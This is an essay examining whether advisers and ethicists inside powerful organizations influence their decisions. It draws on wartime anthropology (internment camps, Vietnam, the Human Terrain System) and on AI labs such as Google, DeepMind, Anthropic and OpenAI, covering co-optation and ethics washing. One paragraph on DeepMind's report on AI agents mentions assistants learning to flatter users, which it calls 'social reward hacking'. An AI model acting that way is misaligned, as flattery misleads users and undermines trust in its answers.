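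An adviser can meet powerful people, be popular with them and hear them quote her work without influencing their decisions. Leon Goure, the RAND analyst who reported that bombing was wearing down the Viet Cong, met powerful officials who liked him and quoted his work. But the Air Force believed in bombing long before it heard from him, and the United States would very probably have kept bombing without his research. He may only have made officials more confident of what they already thought.

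Nobody can observe what an organization would have decided without the advice. The nearest substitutes are a record of its plans before it received the advice and the conduct of similar organizations that had no such adviser.

### Analysts in the internment camps

In 1942 the US Army removed 110,000 people of Japanese ancestry from the West Coast, two-thirds of them American citizens, and the War Relocation Authority held them in ten camps. Alexander Leighton, a Navy psychiatrist who had done fieldwork with Navajo and Inuit communities, led a research unit at the Poston camp in Arizona. The unit worked under the Office of Indian Affairs and collected data only there, according to Densho Encyclopedia's *Bureau of Sociological Research, Poston*.

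Late that year a strike at Poston and a disturbance at the Manzanar camp in California convinced officials in Washington that they needed to know more about the people they were holding. They decided to put a "community analyst" in every camp. Edward Spicer, an anthropologist from Leighton's unit, became head of the analysts and described their work to the AAA after the war.

The analysts lived in staff housing and reported to the camp director, so some inmates took them for spies. Some staff suspected them of spying for Washington. *Applied Anthropology in the War Relocation Authority* (Spicer, 1945) describes their job as finding the causes of friction and helping the program run more smoothly. The authority had already settled its main aims, which were to move inmates to towns away from the West Coast and close the camps early.

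When the analysts asked inmates about this plan, most said moving during the war was not in their interest. The authority kept the plan and looked for better ways to persuade them. So the analysts had some influence over its methods but none over its aims. Spicer also conceded that their early recommendations on avoiding trouble mattered little, because senior staff had mostly reached the same conclusions by the time the analysts wrote them up. He thought the reports did more good by teaching the staff how inmates saw things. That is plausible, but he gave no example of a decision that this understanding changed.

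The analysts' work most clearly affected a policy that hurt many of the inmates. In early 1943 the government asked inmates in a questionnaire, among other things, whether they would serve in the US armed forces and whether they would renounce allegiance to the Japanese emperor. Immigrants from Japan could not become US citizens, so a "yes" to the second question might leave them stateless. According to Densho (2021), an organization that preserves the history of the camps, the authority treated a "no" to either question as disloyalty and moved those who gave one to a separate camp at Tule Lake, California. The analysts recorded inmates' attitudes and shared their findings with the staff. Spicer later wrote that these findings were "most clearly manifest" in the segregation policy. Peter Suzuki, a critic of the analysts, claims that Spicer also searched their reports for inmates to segregate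 and identified about thirty.

The analysts also predicted how the authority's policies would turn out. According to Suzuki, in *Anthropologists in the Wartime Camps for Japanese Americans*, only Marvin Opler's predictions proved correct, and his critical analysis was rejected. If Suzuki is right, the analyst with the best judgment had less influence than colleagues who were wrong.

None of the analysts had been hired to ask whether the government should have imprisoned Japanese Americans. Spicer (1979), in *Anthropologists and the War Relocation Authority*, began by quoting a Yale law dean who had called the evacuation America's "worst wartime mistake", but as Densho points out, he then defended the authority as an institution devoted to restoring human rights. Later critics have blamed the analysts for objecting only in internal reports. The people who received those reports could not have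 reversed the removal even if they had agreed, because the Army had ordered it.

### Leighton's advice on Japan

Leighton moved to Washington with several of his Japanese American assistants to study Japanese morale for the Office of War Information, the government's propaganda agency. Decades later, in *Interview with Alec Leighton* (Barkow, 1989), he described two pieces of advice the unit had given.

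The first was about Japanese soldiers who held out on Pacific islands until American troops had killed nearly all of them. Experts on Japan said that nothing would make such men surrender. Leighton's unit doubted that any large group of people lacked a fear of death, and its intelligence suggested that many soldiers held out because they expected torture. Chinese communist forces had achieved some success by sending a prisoner back to talk to his comrades, so the unit proposed a similar appeal over loudspeakers. The military resisted at first but later tried it, and surrenders, which had been rare, became frequent.

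This is good evidence of influence, because the authorities had been sure the idea would fail and presumably would not have tried it so soon on their own. But the evidence comes from Leighton's memory, and Japan was losing the war by then, which may also have made its soldiers more willing to surrender.

The second piece of advice was to stop threatening the Emperor. By the spring of 1945 the unit believed that Japan wanted peace and that fear for the Emperor was the main thing keeping it in the war. Leighton's superiors took this to President Roosevelt without success. They then tried President Truman and Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, and by Leighton's account both men laughed at them. Leighton may have been unfair to Stimson, who advised Truman that July to let Japan keep its dynasty. The United States did leave the Emperor on his throne, but Leighton told Barkow that he didn't know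 whether his unit had contributed to that. The acting secretary of state and the head of naval intelligence had been arguing for the same thing, so the United States could easily have made the same decision without any social scientists.

In a 1949 book, Leighton wrote that administrators use social science as a drunk uses a lamppost, for support rather than illumination. O'Toole (2013), in *MIT Sloan Sports Analytics Conference Quotes*, traced an earlier version about statistics to a 1937 *Reader's Digest*, which credited the writer Andrew Lang. Leighton's comparison fits Goure's admirers in the Air Force better than it fits the camps, where the War Relocation Authority did want to learn from its surveys, but only how to get people to do what it had already decided they should do.

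### Gerald Hickey in Vietnam

Gerald Hickey was an American anthropologist who worked for RAND in Vietnam for much of the war. In early 1962 he studied the "strategic hamlet" program with John Donnell, who later interviewed Viet Cong prisoners for the morale study. Under the program, the South Vietnamese government was fortifying villages to cut the guerrillas off from the farmers who fed them. Farmers told the two researchers that they had to dig ditches and build fences without pay, when they needed the time for their crops. Hickey and Donnell warned that villagers would support the hamlets only if their own lives got better.

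They took these findings to the Pentagon. According to Hickey, a Marine general, Victor Krulak, pounded his desk and said that the peasants would have to do whatever the program needed. The government kept building hamlets quickly, and the program fell apart after a coup killed President Ngo Dinh Diem in November 1963.

In 1967 Hickey made the much bolder argument that the South's religious, ethnic and political groups, including the Viet Cong's political organization, could reach an accommodation and share power. Washington and Saigon were both trying to defeat that organization, and neither took up the idea. Hickey, who received a Defense Department medal for distinguished public service, also spent years among the peoples of the Central Highlands and opposed moving them from their villages by force. The moves continued, and by the end of the war most highlanders had lost their homes at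 least once.

An army can ignore advice about methods as well as advice about aims. In the hamlet study, Hickey and Donnell explained how to make an existing program work, but they failed to persuade the Pentagon. Even if they had persuaded everyone there, the farmers might still not have been paid, because Diem's government ran the hamlets.

The loudspeakers may have fared better because they were cheap, an officer could try them on one island and see the result within days, and nobody had to admit a mistake first. An official who accepted the hamlet study had to concede that a program he was promoting made enemies of the farmers it was supposed to protect. An ethicist at an AI lab might expect similar treatment. A new warning message is easy to test on a few users, but it is much harder for executives to accept a finding that the company's most popular product is bad for its users.

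### A test for ethics offices

Outsiders seldom have the records to judge individual decisions. In *How Can We Know if You are Serious?*, Biddle, Nelson and Olugbade (2025) instead look at where an ethics office sits in its organization to assess whether the office is merely symbolic, meaning that it advertises ethical values but does not change what the organization does. (Justin Biddle is a policy scholar at Georgia Tech, not the reporter who wrote about the Pentagon's AI contracts.)

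They borrow a theory of power inside companies that David Hickson and colleagues published in 1971. A department has power if it meets three conditions, each at least to some degree:

- It copes with uncertainty, by managing decisions whose results the organization cannot predict.
- It is hard to replace, because nobody else in the organization or for hire has the same expertise.
- It is central: its work connects with that of other departments, and if it stopped, the organization's main work would quickly suffer.

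Biddle and colleagues use Google's Advanced Technology External Advisory Council as their example of an office without power. Google announced the council on March 26, 2019, to advise on hard questions such as facial recognition, and dissolved it nine days later after people inside and outside the company protested its membership. The table adds a Human Terrain Team and the Anthropic team that writes Claude's constitution, judged only on public facts.

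| Condition | Google's council | Human Terrain Team | Anthropic's character team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copes with uncertainty | Barely: four meetings a year, and advice that Google could ignore | Yes: reported what local people wanted and feared | Yes: works out how Claude should act in situations nobody foresaw |
| Hard to replace | No: its members were unpaid outsiders, and Google could ask others | Mostly: brigades had no other unit doing sustained research on civilians | Partly: few people have done this work, but others could learn it |
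| Central | No: Google's work went on without it | Weakly: the brigade staff used its reports but could plan without them | Largely: Anthropic trains Claude on what the team writes |

The council never met, so its failing grade is a prediction based on its design, though a safe one. Thousands of Google employees signed a petition against one of its members, Kay Coles James, the president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, and Google closed the council within days. Those employees probably had more influence than the council would have had in a year. This fits the theory of Biddle and colleagues, who expect ethics to gain power inside a company when customers, regulators or hard-to-replace workers can punish the company for ignoring it.

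More than a third of the deployed Human Terrain Team staff quit in 2009, and the brigades went on fighting, which suggests that the teams were not essential. Many brigade commanders said they valued their teams highly, but a commander could still manage without one. A team's power therefore depended on the officer it worked for. Even under a sympathetic commander, a report on the man who shouted about the wheat field in Babaji had influence only if farmers there got their seed sooner because of it.

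The character team does best, with two reservations. First, if all its members resigned, Anthropic could presumably train its next model on the existing constitution, so the company's main work might not suffer quickly. Second, the team seems to have power over how Claude behaves, but no public evidence shows that it influences when Anthropic releases a model or who can buy it. OpenAI publishes a similar document and is not known to employ any philosophers, so a lab can evidently produce such a text without them. The team's influence is the difference between Claude as it is and as Anthropic would have built it without them, which nobody outside the company can measure.

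### Power without better ethics

An office could meet all three conditions without making anything more ethical. For example, an office might review a chatbot before release and find that it sometimes insults celebrities and gives poor advice to people in debt. The office delays the release until engineers have fixed the insults, because a newspaper would print them, but it lets the bad advice through because the people who follow it will blame themselves. This office is powerful by the three conditions, since it copes with uncertainty about the press and regulators, knows things about them that no engineer knows, and can stop a product. Yet it has protected the company and left the worse harm in place.

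Biddle and colleagues have a partial answer. They define an ethics office as one that works to align a company's AI with ethical values, and they would ask whether it justifies its demands by those values. That test would exclude a department that openly did public relations. But the office in the example could cite respect for persons when it fixed the insults and respect for users' autonomy when it ignored the advice. The problem is worse if, as in their account, an office becomes powerful because customers or regulators might punish the company, since the office will then have less power over harms that are harder to see.

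They acknowledge that an office with real power may be too small for the company, may apply its principles only when that is convenient, or may help to cover up misconduct. But they are too quick to infer that a powerful ethics office must do some ethical good. Under the theory they borrow, an office is powerful if other departments depend on it, whatever it uses that dependence for. The internment analysts had their clearest effect on segregation.

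The test can also miss influence. Biddle and colleagues accept an anonymous reviewer's suggestion that an office with no power could put up flyers about social responsibility, and that a researcher might read one and think again. Leighton's unit in Washington is a more significant example. It probably changed how the armed forces got enemy soldiers to surrender, even though they could have carried on without it.

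### Seventy workshops at Google

Google's "Moral Imagination" program had no power to stop anything and tried to change how engineers thought about their work. Its staff ran more than 70 workshops for about 1,000 people between 2019 and 2025. *Epistemic Trust as a Mechanism for Ethics Integration* (Lange, Keeling and colleagues, 2026) describes the workshops and explains why many went badly.

Teams volunteered for the workshops. A facilitator first talked to whoever had requested the workshop and wrote a story about the team's technology some years in the future. In a one- or two-day session, participants played users, regulators, people who might misuse the product and others it would affect. They then discussed which values were at stake and what they were responsible for. Finally, they drafted "Responsibility Objectives", specific promises to investigate or redesign something, for the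 planning documents the team already used. Facilitators also invited teams to ask whether they should be building the product at all.

Lange and colleagues studied the workshops' documents and the facilitators' notes, interviewed facilitators and some participants, and observed ten sessions. They identified 24 ways a workshop could lose the engineers' trust. In one, a facilitator got a technical detail wrong, the engineers exchanged glances, and several withdrew from the discussion until a colleague who knew the system stepped in. In another, a senior manager spoke first and presented the ethical questions as justifications for decisions he had already made, while junior staff kept quiet. Some engineers agreed that a problem was serious but said it was the legal department's responsibility. Teams tended to postpone the workshop when they most needed it, close to a launch.

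Engineers listened more readily if the facilitator showed that ethics served the team's goals. This method had an inherent risk, because a facilitator who had presented ethics as good for the product then found it harder to argue against the product.

The study offers little evidence of influence, as its authors acknowledge. They did not formally measure outcomes or systematically record whether teams kept their promises. They did notice that objectives in a team's planning documents continued to receive attention, while workshops that ended in general discussion usually had little visible effect. Continued attention is a promising sign, but a team may write down an objective it would have pursued anyway. None of the five episodes they recount in detail ends with a team dropping a project or delaying a launch. In one, the team shelved its objectives after a reorganization changed the project,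 though discussion of the ethical questions continued on its internal website.

All seven authors worked for Google or Google DeepMind when they did the research, one of them partly as a visiting scientist. Three still worked there when the paper came out, and they own stock in Alphabet, Google's parent company, as part of their normal pay. The authors acknowledge that they cannot rule out bias in their own favor. The paper is not promotional, since it describes two dozen kinds of failure, but nearly all of these are failures to engage a team. A company can publish those more comfortably than a case in which management shipped a product even though the team had become convinced it was harmful.

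Google could easily run a better study. It could let teams volunteer as before, randomly choose half of them to go first, and have someone who doesn't know which teams went first compare the two groups' design documents six months later. That would show whether the workshops change the decisions of teams that want them. The results would be weak evidence about the rest of the company, which has more than 180,000 employees, because the teams most hostile to the idea never sign up.

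### A philosopher at Google DeepMind

Iason Gabriel, a political philosopher, has worked at Google DeepMind since 2017 and was for a time the only philosopher at any leading AI lab. TNW's *Meet the philosopher inside Google DeepMind* summarizes a June 2026 Guardian profile of him. In a 2020 paper, Gabriel argued that making a machine follow a set of values is hard, and that choosing the values is harder when people disagree so deeply. He and his team later wrote a 267-page report on AI agents. It treats alignment as a relationship among the AI, its user, its developer and society, so an assistant that does whatever its user asks can still be misaligned. The report also discusses assistants learning to flatter people, which Gabriel calls "social reward hacking".

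According to the profile, Google trains its models not to pretend to be people partly because of Gabriel's work. This is the right kind of claim because it concerns a specific decision, but Google had other reasons to make that decision. The European Union's AI Act requires companies to ensure that people know when they are dealing with an AI system, and a chatbot that posed as human would embarrass any large company. Gabriel may have led Google to make the decision sooner, or persuaded it to cover less obvious pretenses, such as a chatbot talking about its childhood. An early draft of the training guidelines would help settle the question.

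According to TNW, the profile presents commercial pressure as the real test of his position. Much of Google's future now depends on DeepMind, whose chief executive, Demis Hassabis, has described the AI race as "wartime". Helen King, who sets the company's strategy on responsible AI, compares the work to making a knife. The maker can't control how people use it, but can cover the blade and warn them. The comparison is a reasonable description of safety work on a product, but it assumes that the company will make the knife and leaves out the choice of customers, which a manufacturer does control.

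In 2026, when Google was deciding whether to sign an AI deal with the Pentagon, Alex Turner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, tried to stop the deal. Turner's *Why I Left Google DeepMind* describes a lunch with Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, who had signed a court brief supporting Anthropic in its own dispute with the Pentagon. According to Turner, senior managers insisted that Google would not give in, and nobody evaluated a framework he had proposed. This is only one side of the story, and Turner resigned over the deal, but Google did sign it. Turner had better access than most employees and a sympathetic listener near the top of the company, but he did not change the decision.

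### Evidence an outsider could ask for

Biddle and colleagues suggest several questions for a company that advertises an ethics office. Can the office refuse to approve a project, and has it ever done so? Do other departments obey it? How large are its staff and budget compared with those of the engineers it oversees? Can the company fire the office's members, and does it make former employees sign agreements not to criticize the company? They argue that a company boasting of its ethics owes the public answers, and that silence is a reason, though not a conclusive one, to suspect ethics washing.

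Silence is weaker evidence than they suggest, because companies ignore most questionnaires. A fluent answer is not worth much either, since the office that handles reputational risk will probably write it. Documents from the time of a decision would be more useful:

- **Drafts with dates.** A model's guidelines before and after an ethicist commented on them show what changed, and notes from the same weeks may show whether anyone else was asking for the change.
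- **Refusals and overrulings.** An office that has blocked nothing in three years may have had no serious objection, or may have learned not to raise one. The number of times executives overruled it helps to distinguish the two.
- **Costly decisions that nobody outside would have noticed.** If the office in the chatbot example had delayed the release to fix the debt advice, reputation would hardly explain it.
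- **Comparisons.** When only some teams work with ethicists, the company can check whether those teams' products differ from the others', provided that it allows for which teams volunteered.

A lab will not want to publish many of these records, and some would expose trade secrets or employees' private objections. It could show them to an outside auditor who publishes only the totals and a judgment. The auditor should choose the period and ask for every recommendation the office made in it, including those that had no effect. If the lab picks the examples, it can leave out an ethicist's rejected advice on a product launch and submit records from a month when everyone agreed to reword a warning.

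## Co-optation

An ethicist whose advice a lab rejects can still be useful to the lab. The company can put her photograph on its website, send her to conferences, and mention her when a senator asks whether anyone there thinks about ethics. Co-optation is the process by which a would-be critic or reformer comes to serve the organization's ends. It takes two forms:

- Lent legitimacy: her aims stay the same, but her presence makes the company look more trustworthy than it is.
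- Drift: her aims change. She arrives wanting to stop the company from doing something, and three years later she wants to help it do the same thing well.

Both forms differ from bribery, in which an adviser knowingly trades a conclusion for money. An adviser who has drifted believes what she says. An adviser who lends legitimacy may say nothing false, and may not even know that the company is using her name.

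Drift is hard to tell apart from honest persuasion, because some of what people learn at a lab ought to change their minds. Suppose an ethicist decides that a chatbot is safe for teenagers after reading the company's test results. If the results convinced her only because a friend at the next desk had produced them, and would not have done so at a university, she drifted. She may not be able to tell whether that happened. Before he started at Anthropic, Carlsmith declined to promise that his views would never move toward those of his new colleagues. His reason, that he had no strong grounds yet to mistrust his future conclusions, is fair, but someone about to drift could give the same one.

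### Two ethicists with the same advice

Suppose Ana and Ben work for rival labs, and each writes a memo advising against selling a companion chatbot to anyone under 18. Ana's lab drops the plan, and nobody outside the lab hears her name. Ben's lab ignores his memo and sells the chatbot to teenagers. When parents complain, it arranges for a magazine to interview Ben about his work on children's welfare.

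Ben's company has co-opted him, even though he hasn't changed his mind and everything he tells the magazine may be true. Ana's company also benefits from her advice, since it avoids a scandal, but it hasn't co-opted her because she got the reform she wanted. Ben's employer used his name as a substitute for reform.

An adviser lends a company legitimacy, in the sense that matters here, only when the public gives the company more credit than her work has earned it. Ben would have lacked influence but lent no legitimacy if the magazine had never called. Ana would lend none even if her lab decided to publicize her, because parents would be right to trust it more about teenagers. By that standard, nobody can judge Sam Altman's remark about consulting "hundreds of moral philosophers" without knowing what OpenAI changed after talking to them.

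Ana's judgment could still drift. Suppose she writes memos for five more years and gradually learns which recommendations the executives will accept. She stops making the others, and eventually stops thinking of them. By the fifth year the lab follows all of her advice, and she looks highly successful even though the company has co-opted her too.

### How aims drift

An organization can fill an ethics team with agreeable people without changing anybody's mind, because people who object to its purpose rarely apply. Most of the likely critics of HTS never applied, and some of the people it hired had no intention of reforming the Army. Nicholas Krohley, for example, called himself a paid servant of the Army. The Army did not co-opt him, because he had not planned to be a critic.

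Labs select people too. In *Some Memories of Early Anthropic*, Ivan Vendrov (2026) recalls joining the company in late 2022, when it had about forty people. He was leaning toward a short contract at OpenAI until one of Anthropic's founders told him that serious people in Washington were watching AI closely and trusted the founder. He now thinks that was when he decided to join. A recruiter then asked whether he would like to pledge two-thirds of his stock to charity, as the founders had. He said yes, though he could not quite tell whether the job depended on his answer. The pledge probably helped to select believers, since a cynic would find it expensive.

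Vendrov was a junior employee recalling a few months, and he warns readers not to treat his account as a description of Anthropic in general. The company has also grown much larger. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) puts its staff at more than 5,000 and reports that most early employees came from the AI safety community, the researchers and policy specialists who worry that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. Former employees told Nolan that the company had at times struggled to keep that culture. A spokesperson replied that Anthropic remained true to its vision of putting safety and people at the center.

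Loyalty grows after someone joins. A social scientist on a Human Terrain Team traveled with soldiers who might have to save her life. After a few weeks, "the Army" meant particular people whom she did not want to see blown up. This helps explain why one team member in Afghanistan quietly passed on news of Taliban movements. That may even have been the right thing to do, since an aim can drift and occasionally end up better than it was.

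Nobody at a lab depends on colleagues for survival, but people do become friends with them. In the comments under Carlsmith's essay, an Anthropic employee said that owning company stock had hardly any effect on their judgment. The employee said other pressures were stronger, including the social environment, a secure high-status job, reluctance to hurt people's feelings, and "inner ring dynamics of being in the know about things". Another reader replied that people do not notice everything that influences them, which is true of friendships as much as of stock.

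Vendrov's account shows how co-optation can feel. The company had told him that he could help decide how to use its models for good, but by November he found that it had already made most of those decisions. He also doubted that its alignment research would work for more powerful systems. Yet his colleagues were brilliant, the leaders responded well to criticism, and he could not win any of the arguments. "I swallow my doubts", he writes. He was still unconvinced, but he concluded that he needed to work harder and find better evidence. An outsider that winter would have taken him for a supporter.

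New employees also pick up their employer's vocabulary. Lieutenant Colonel Edward Villacres, who led a Human Terrain Team in Iraq, compared the team's work to that of a map analyst who explains the bridges and rivers. Critics thought the phrase "human terrain" encouraged soldiers to see people as ground to capture. The American Anthropological Association's commission noticed something similar in the military's habit of calling occupations "liberations". Vocabulary can determine which objections people are able to record, though few linguists think it controls thought. If a lab asks its ethicist to rate each risk by likelihood and severity, for example, she has nowhere to write that the company should not sell the product at all.

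In *Thinkers Into Hinkers?*, Akyol (2026) makes a version of this argument about AI companies. He coins "hinker" for someone who helps carry out a framework without asking whether it is justified. As ethics turns into audits and checklists, he writes, "Questions become metrics." The philosopher Luciano Floridi has proposed that lab philosophers keep a university chair and the right to dissent, but Akyol replies that the daily work may change how they think no matter who pays them. He presents this as a warning and does not accuse any particular philosopher. It is still unclear how to recognize a hinker, since writing a constitution for a model means both building a framework and deciding what belongs in it.

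At Anthropic, much of the shared language comes from leadership. According to Slashdot's *Anthropic's Safety-Conscious Corporate Culture Still Envisions Superintelligent AI* (2026), summarizing a Washington Post report, Dario Amodei leads the staff through essays, long memos and twice-monthly talks that people jokingly call "Dario Vision Quests". The joke suggests that at least some of the staff keep a little distance.

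The last route is making small compromises to keep access. An ethicist disagrees with a product decision but expects a more important one next quarter, so she softens her memo to make sure she is invited to that meeting. When next quarter comes, a still more important decision lies ahead. Each compromise is sensible by itself, because one objection usually matters less than continued access. But if she reasons this way every time, she never objects, even though she never decided to stop. Companies can reason this way too. In a footnote, Carlsmith says that Anthropic should use its "crying danger" points wisely, because its warnings are unusually credible. He is probably right, but outsiders can't distinguish somebody who always saves points for later from somebody who has nothing to warn about.

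One defense against co-optation is to set a limit before the compromises begin. Under Carlsmith's agreement with Anthropic, the company must approve what he publishes about his work there. He can write freely about everything else, including AI, provided he makes clear that he speaks only for himself. He also keeps Anthropic's communications staff informally updated. If he finds he cannot do roughly the public writing he wants, he will treat that as a strong reason to leave.

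The evidence for drift is mostly anecdotal, and it is biased. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who quit Anthropic in September 2026 over safety, later spoke at a protest outside its headquarters. People like him show that drift is not inevitable, but they are the people journalists hear from, while a colleague who has drifted stays at work and sees nothing to report. A lab could study drift properly by asking new employees and people who turned down its job offers for their views on ten disputed decisions, then asking both groups again two years later. If both groups' views had changed equally, outside events would probably explain the change. If only the employees' views had changed, the lab would still have to work out how much they had learned from evidence that outsiders never saw.

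### The argument for working inside

People who take these jobs in spite of the risks usually rely on an argument with four premises:

1. The organization will do the work whether or not this person joins.
2. From inside, she will improve some of its decisions.
3. She could do less good anywhere else.
4. The good she does inside outweighs the legitimacy she lends.

Montgomery McFate made the case for defense work in a 2005 article in *Military Review*. She complained that anthropologists had retreated to the universities after Vietnam and left the armed forces ignorant of the societies they fought in. The military would look for cultural knowledge anyway, she argued, and if anthropologists refused to supply it, people who knew less would. When others accused her of militarizing anthropology, she replied that she was anthropologizing the military. She also wrote that the discipline originated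 in warfare against tribal peoples. Historians can dispute that, but it explains why she did not think anthropologists could regain their innocence by refusing military work.

Carlsmith's case for joining Anthropic is much more hesitant. He thought working there might be his best way to help the world through the arrival of advanced AI, and that this was plausible enough to be worth trying. He believed his background suited him to writing Claude's constitution. He also wanted to see up close the forces he had been writing about for years. He felt worse about an AI industry without Anthropic. An AI company can study dangerous behavior in the newest models, publish what it finds and support sensible regulation, and he thought Anthropic was unusually likely to do so. But he was less sure than he wanted to be that the company did more good than harm.

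He wrote of the job he was about to start that "this is not something that we are ready to do." He believed that Anthropic had a serious chance of playing an important role in human extinction, and that no private company should be able to impose such a risk on everyone. He thought neither Anthropic nor anyone else had an adequate plan for building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and he did not think medical or economic benefits could justify trying under current conditions.

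One reader wrote that the essay "reads as a full justification for not working at Anthropic". Another answered that Carlsmith weighed the objections differently. He also said the decision did not depend entirely on whether the company did more good than harm, since a person can do good work inside a harmful institution.

HTS tests the first premise, because much of a profession tried to stop the program by refusing to take part. Almost no anthropologists enlisted, according to an essay by Kristian Williams for MERIP, a publisher on Middle Eastern politics. The Army hired people from other disciplines, and the program grew quickly, so McFate was right that it would go ahead. One recruit hoped to fund a doll factory, which suggests she may also have been right about who would replace the anthropologists.

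The premise that the work will go ahead anyway is just as safe at a lab when it concerns one philosopher, since OpenAI seems to operate without any. But Carlsmith also applies it to whole companies. He thinks the only viable justification for trying to build superintelligence is that somebody else will otherwise build it. Each lab can say this about the others and may be right, but together they are creating the race that each uses as its excuse. In response, Carlsmith supports an enforceable agreement that nobody build superintelligence until people understand how to do it safely. Until such an agreement exists, the premise remains true and gives each company a reason to hurry.

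The first premise also makes the second harder to prove. If the lab would otherwise have hired another philosopher who gave the same advice, this philosopher did not cause the improvement. To make a difference, she has to be better than her replacement, or at least more persistent. Carlsmith admits that Anthropic may already employ too many of the people who worry about AI safety, which would make the next one less useful there. He also questions the value of his own job, since most of the risk of catastrophe may come from models that disobey their constitution, and better wording would not stop those models. He replies that a badly written constitution could also cause disaster, that its content may affect how well training works, and that it matters for other dangers, such as people using AI to seize power.

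HTS supporters offered better-sounding evidence for the second premise. They said the first team had greatly reduced attacks by its brigade in Afghanistan. But the Pentagon did not respond to requests for the data, and Zenia Helbig, a former HTS member, said some of the people who wrote a favorable internal evaluation had a stake in the program.

Carlsmith says the least about the third premise. He calls the value of the other work he could have done a large source of uncertainty but chose not to explain his thinking about it. A reader suggested that he could campaign for an international treaty on AI. Such comparisons are difficult because a job inside a lab can make someone more effective outside it later, which supports taking the job, but only for someone who will actually leave. Coxon's resignation, for example, made headlines around the world largely because he had worked at the company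 he was criticizing.

The fourth premise is the hardest to test, but invented numbers can illustrate what it depends on. Suppose a chatbot harms 1,000 people a year and an ethicist's work cuts that by 10 percent, to 900. If her reputation attracts 5 percent more users, the total rises to 945, and she has still done more good than harm. Her reputation would have to attract about 11 percent more users to cancel out her work. But suppose Congress was also about to pass a law that would have cut the original harm in half, and the company dissuaded it by pointing to its ethics team. Now 900 people are harmed instead of 500. The legitimacy an ethicist lends a company does the most harm when it persuades someone with power over the company not to intervene.

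Carlsmith published his essay partly to show how far his endorsement went. He said he felt better about Anthropic's attitude to safety than about some competitors', and did not see it as his job to defend the company. People who read the essay probably understand this. A senator's aide is more likely to hear only that someone known for worrying about AI has joined Anthropic, which sounds more reassuring the more severe his criticisms were.

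Drift makes these premises harder to recheck, because after three years the job may have changed the employee's judgment. Carlsmith promises to leave if he concludes that joining was a mistake. He also says that a time may come when Anthropic should drop out of the race, but he does not specify in his essay what signs would show this. A written list of such signs, given to a friend who works elsewhere, would be easier to enforce than a promise to keep an open mind.

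### The argument for refusing

In 2007 the Network of Concerned Anthropologists circulated a pledge not to do research or other work in support of counterinsurgency in Iraq or in related parts of the "war on terror". About a thousand people signed it. According to the pledge, such work helped one country occupy another and betrayed the trust of the people anthropologists study, even if its supporters described it as protecting soldiers or promoting understanding. Signers did not have to reject all work for the military, and some accepted work with humanitarian aims. David Price, one of the network's founders, sat on the AAA's commission, which also did not rule out military work in general.

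Anthropologists can use a public pledge to counter the argument that the work will go ahead anyway. One anthropologist's refusal changes nothing, but a thousand who announce their refusal together can deny a program their discipline's credibility. That is roughly what happened to the Human Terrain System (HTS). The signers did not stop the teams, but the Army had to run a cultural program that the American Anthropological Association had condemned.

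Roberto González, an anthropologist at San Jose State University and a founder of the network, thought that HTS was meant both to collect intelligence to rescue a failing occupation and to offer the American public a gentler war that it could feel good about supporting. Army analysts had proudly compared HTS to CORDS, a Vietnam War program that officials presented as humanitarian. González pointed out that CORDS had given rise to the Phoenix Program, which used local information to select suspected communists for arrest or killing. More than 26,000 people died in the program. He feared that the CIA or the Iraqi police could use HTS data in the same way.

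Later accounts of HTS contain few signs that teams helped select targets, so González's worst fear lacks support, though secrecy would have hidden some of the evidence. His point about public relations has held up better, and it does not depend on anyone having read the teams' reports. A photograph of a scholar drinking tea with village elders can improve a war's reputation by itself.

The philosopher Alice Crary (2026), in *How philosophers are giving ideological cover to big AI*, makes a similar charge against parts of her own profession. Her main target is longtermism, the view that the most important moral task is protecting the vast number of people, or digital minds, who could live in the distant future. A longtermist who thinks advanced AI could either create that future or destroy it may see the technology as the world's greatest cause. Crary argues that this view gives AI executives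 a moral excuse for neglecting the harm they cause now, such as biased software, exploited workers and heavy energy use. Elon Musk called one founding longtermist paper "likely the most important paper ever written".

She also examines where the money comes from. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, helped establish a center at Cambridge that studies threats to human survival, as well as the Future of Life Institute, to which Musk gave $14 million. She thinks such institutes make the industry intellectually respectable. She wants measures to keep private money out of journalism, politics and education, and she wants universities to protect the humanities and social sciences, which study injustice in ways that longtermists' abstract methods do not.

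Crary mostly describes outside institutes, so her argument applies only partly to lab ethicists. It fits badly with Carlsmith, who cares a great deal about the long-term future and for that reason concludes that no company should be building superintelligence yet. Crary acknowledges that some of the thinkers she criticizes want to halt AI research altogether. Even they may help the industry deflect criticism, odd as that would be. A company that employs someone who says its product could end the world looks honest, and talk of extinction can make a complaint about energy bills seem petty.

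The findings of the American Anthropological Association's commission support a serious reply to all three critics. The commission concluded that in many situations a neutral position toward security institutions "may be non-existent". People who take part may strengthen policies they oppose, but those who always refuse give up chances to increase understanding and sometimes to act on their own ethics. The commission also found that many military officials had no idea how much the Camelot scandal still mattered to anthropologists and assumed their objections were about current politics. Someone had to talk to those officials to correct the misunderstanding.

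Williams opposes military social science, but he also rejects neutrality. He argues that a rule that researchers must never harm the people they study would protect generals and police chiefs as well as villagers, and so would tend to help whoever already has power. He wants scholars to choose a side and use their knowledge to support it. In an AI lab, an ethicist who promised to harm nobody could never publish a finding that costs her company money.

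But if no position is neutral, joining is not neutral either. The commission's argument refutes the belief that people avoid responsibility by staying away, but it does not show that a job inside is better than testing models from outside, advising Congress or organizing a boycott. Joining also makes it harder to withdraw support, because an employee usually has to resign first and then explain why, while people outside can do it quickly. Nolan describes how some prominent AI safety researchers, once sympathetic to Anthropic, publicly broke with it as it prepared to sell shares. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, told her that Anthropic was "absolutely not the voice of the AI safety community".

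### Ethics washing and OpenAI's vocabulary

Ethics washing means signaling a commitment to ethics without acting on it. Lent legitimacy is one way to do it, but a page of principles can be enough. In *Competing Visions of Ethical AI*, Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo (2026) looked for ethics washing in what OpenAI published between December 2015 and July 2025. They collected 424 articles from the company's website and reviewed 180 research publications it wrote or co-wrote. They used software to count words belonging to 75 concepts and group related phrases into topics, then read the documents that mentioned ethics to see how OpenAI used the word.

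The table shows how often some of the words appeared in the website articles.

| Word | 2019 | 2021 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025, to July |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethics | 2 | 2 | 1 | 7 | 3 |
| Alignment | 5 | 4 | 37 | 40 | 18 |
| Responsible | 8 | 5 | 50 | 28 | 37 |
| Risk | 19 | 12 | 203 | 386 | 199 |
| Safe or safety | 121 | 24 | 384 | 687 | 322 |

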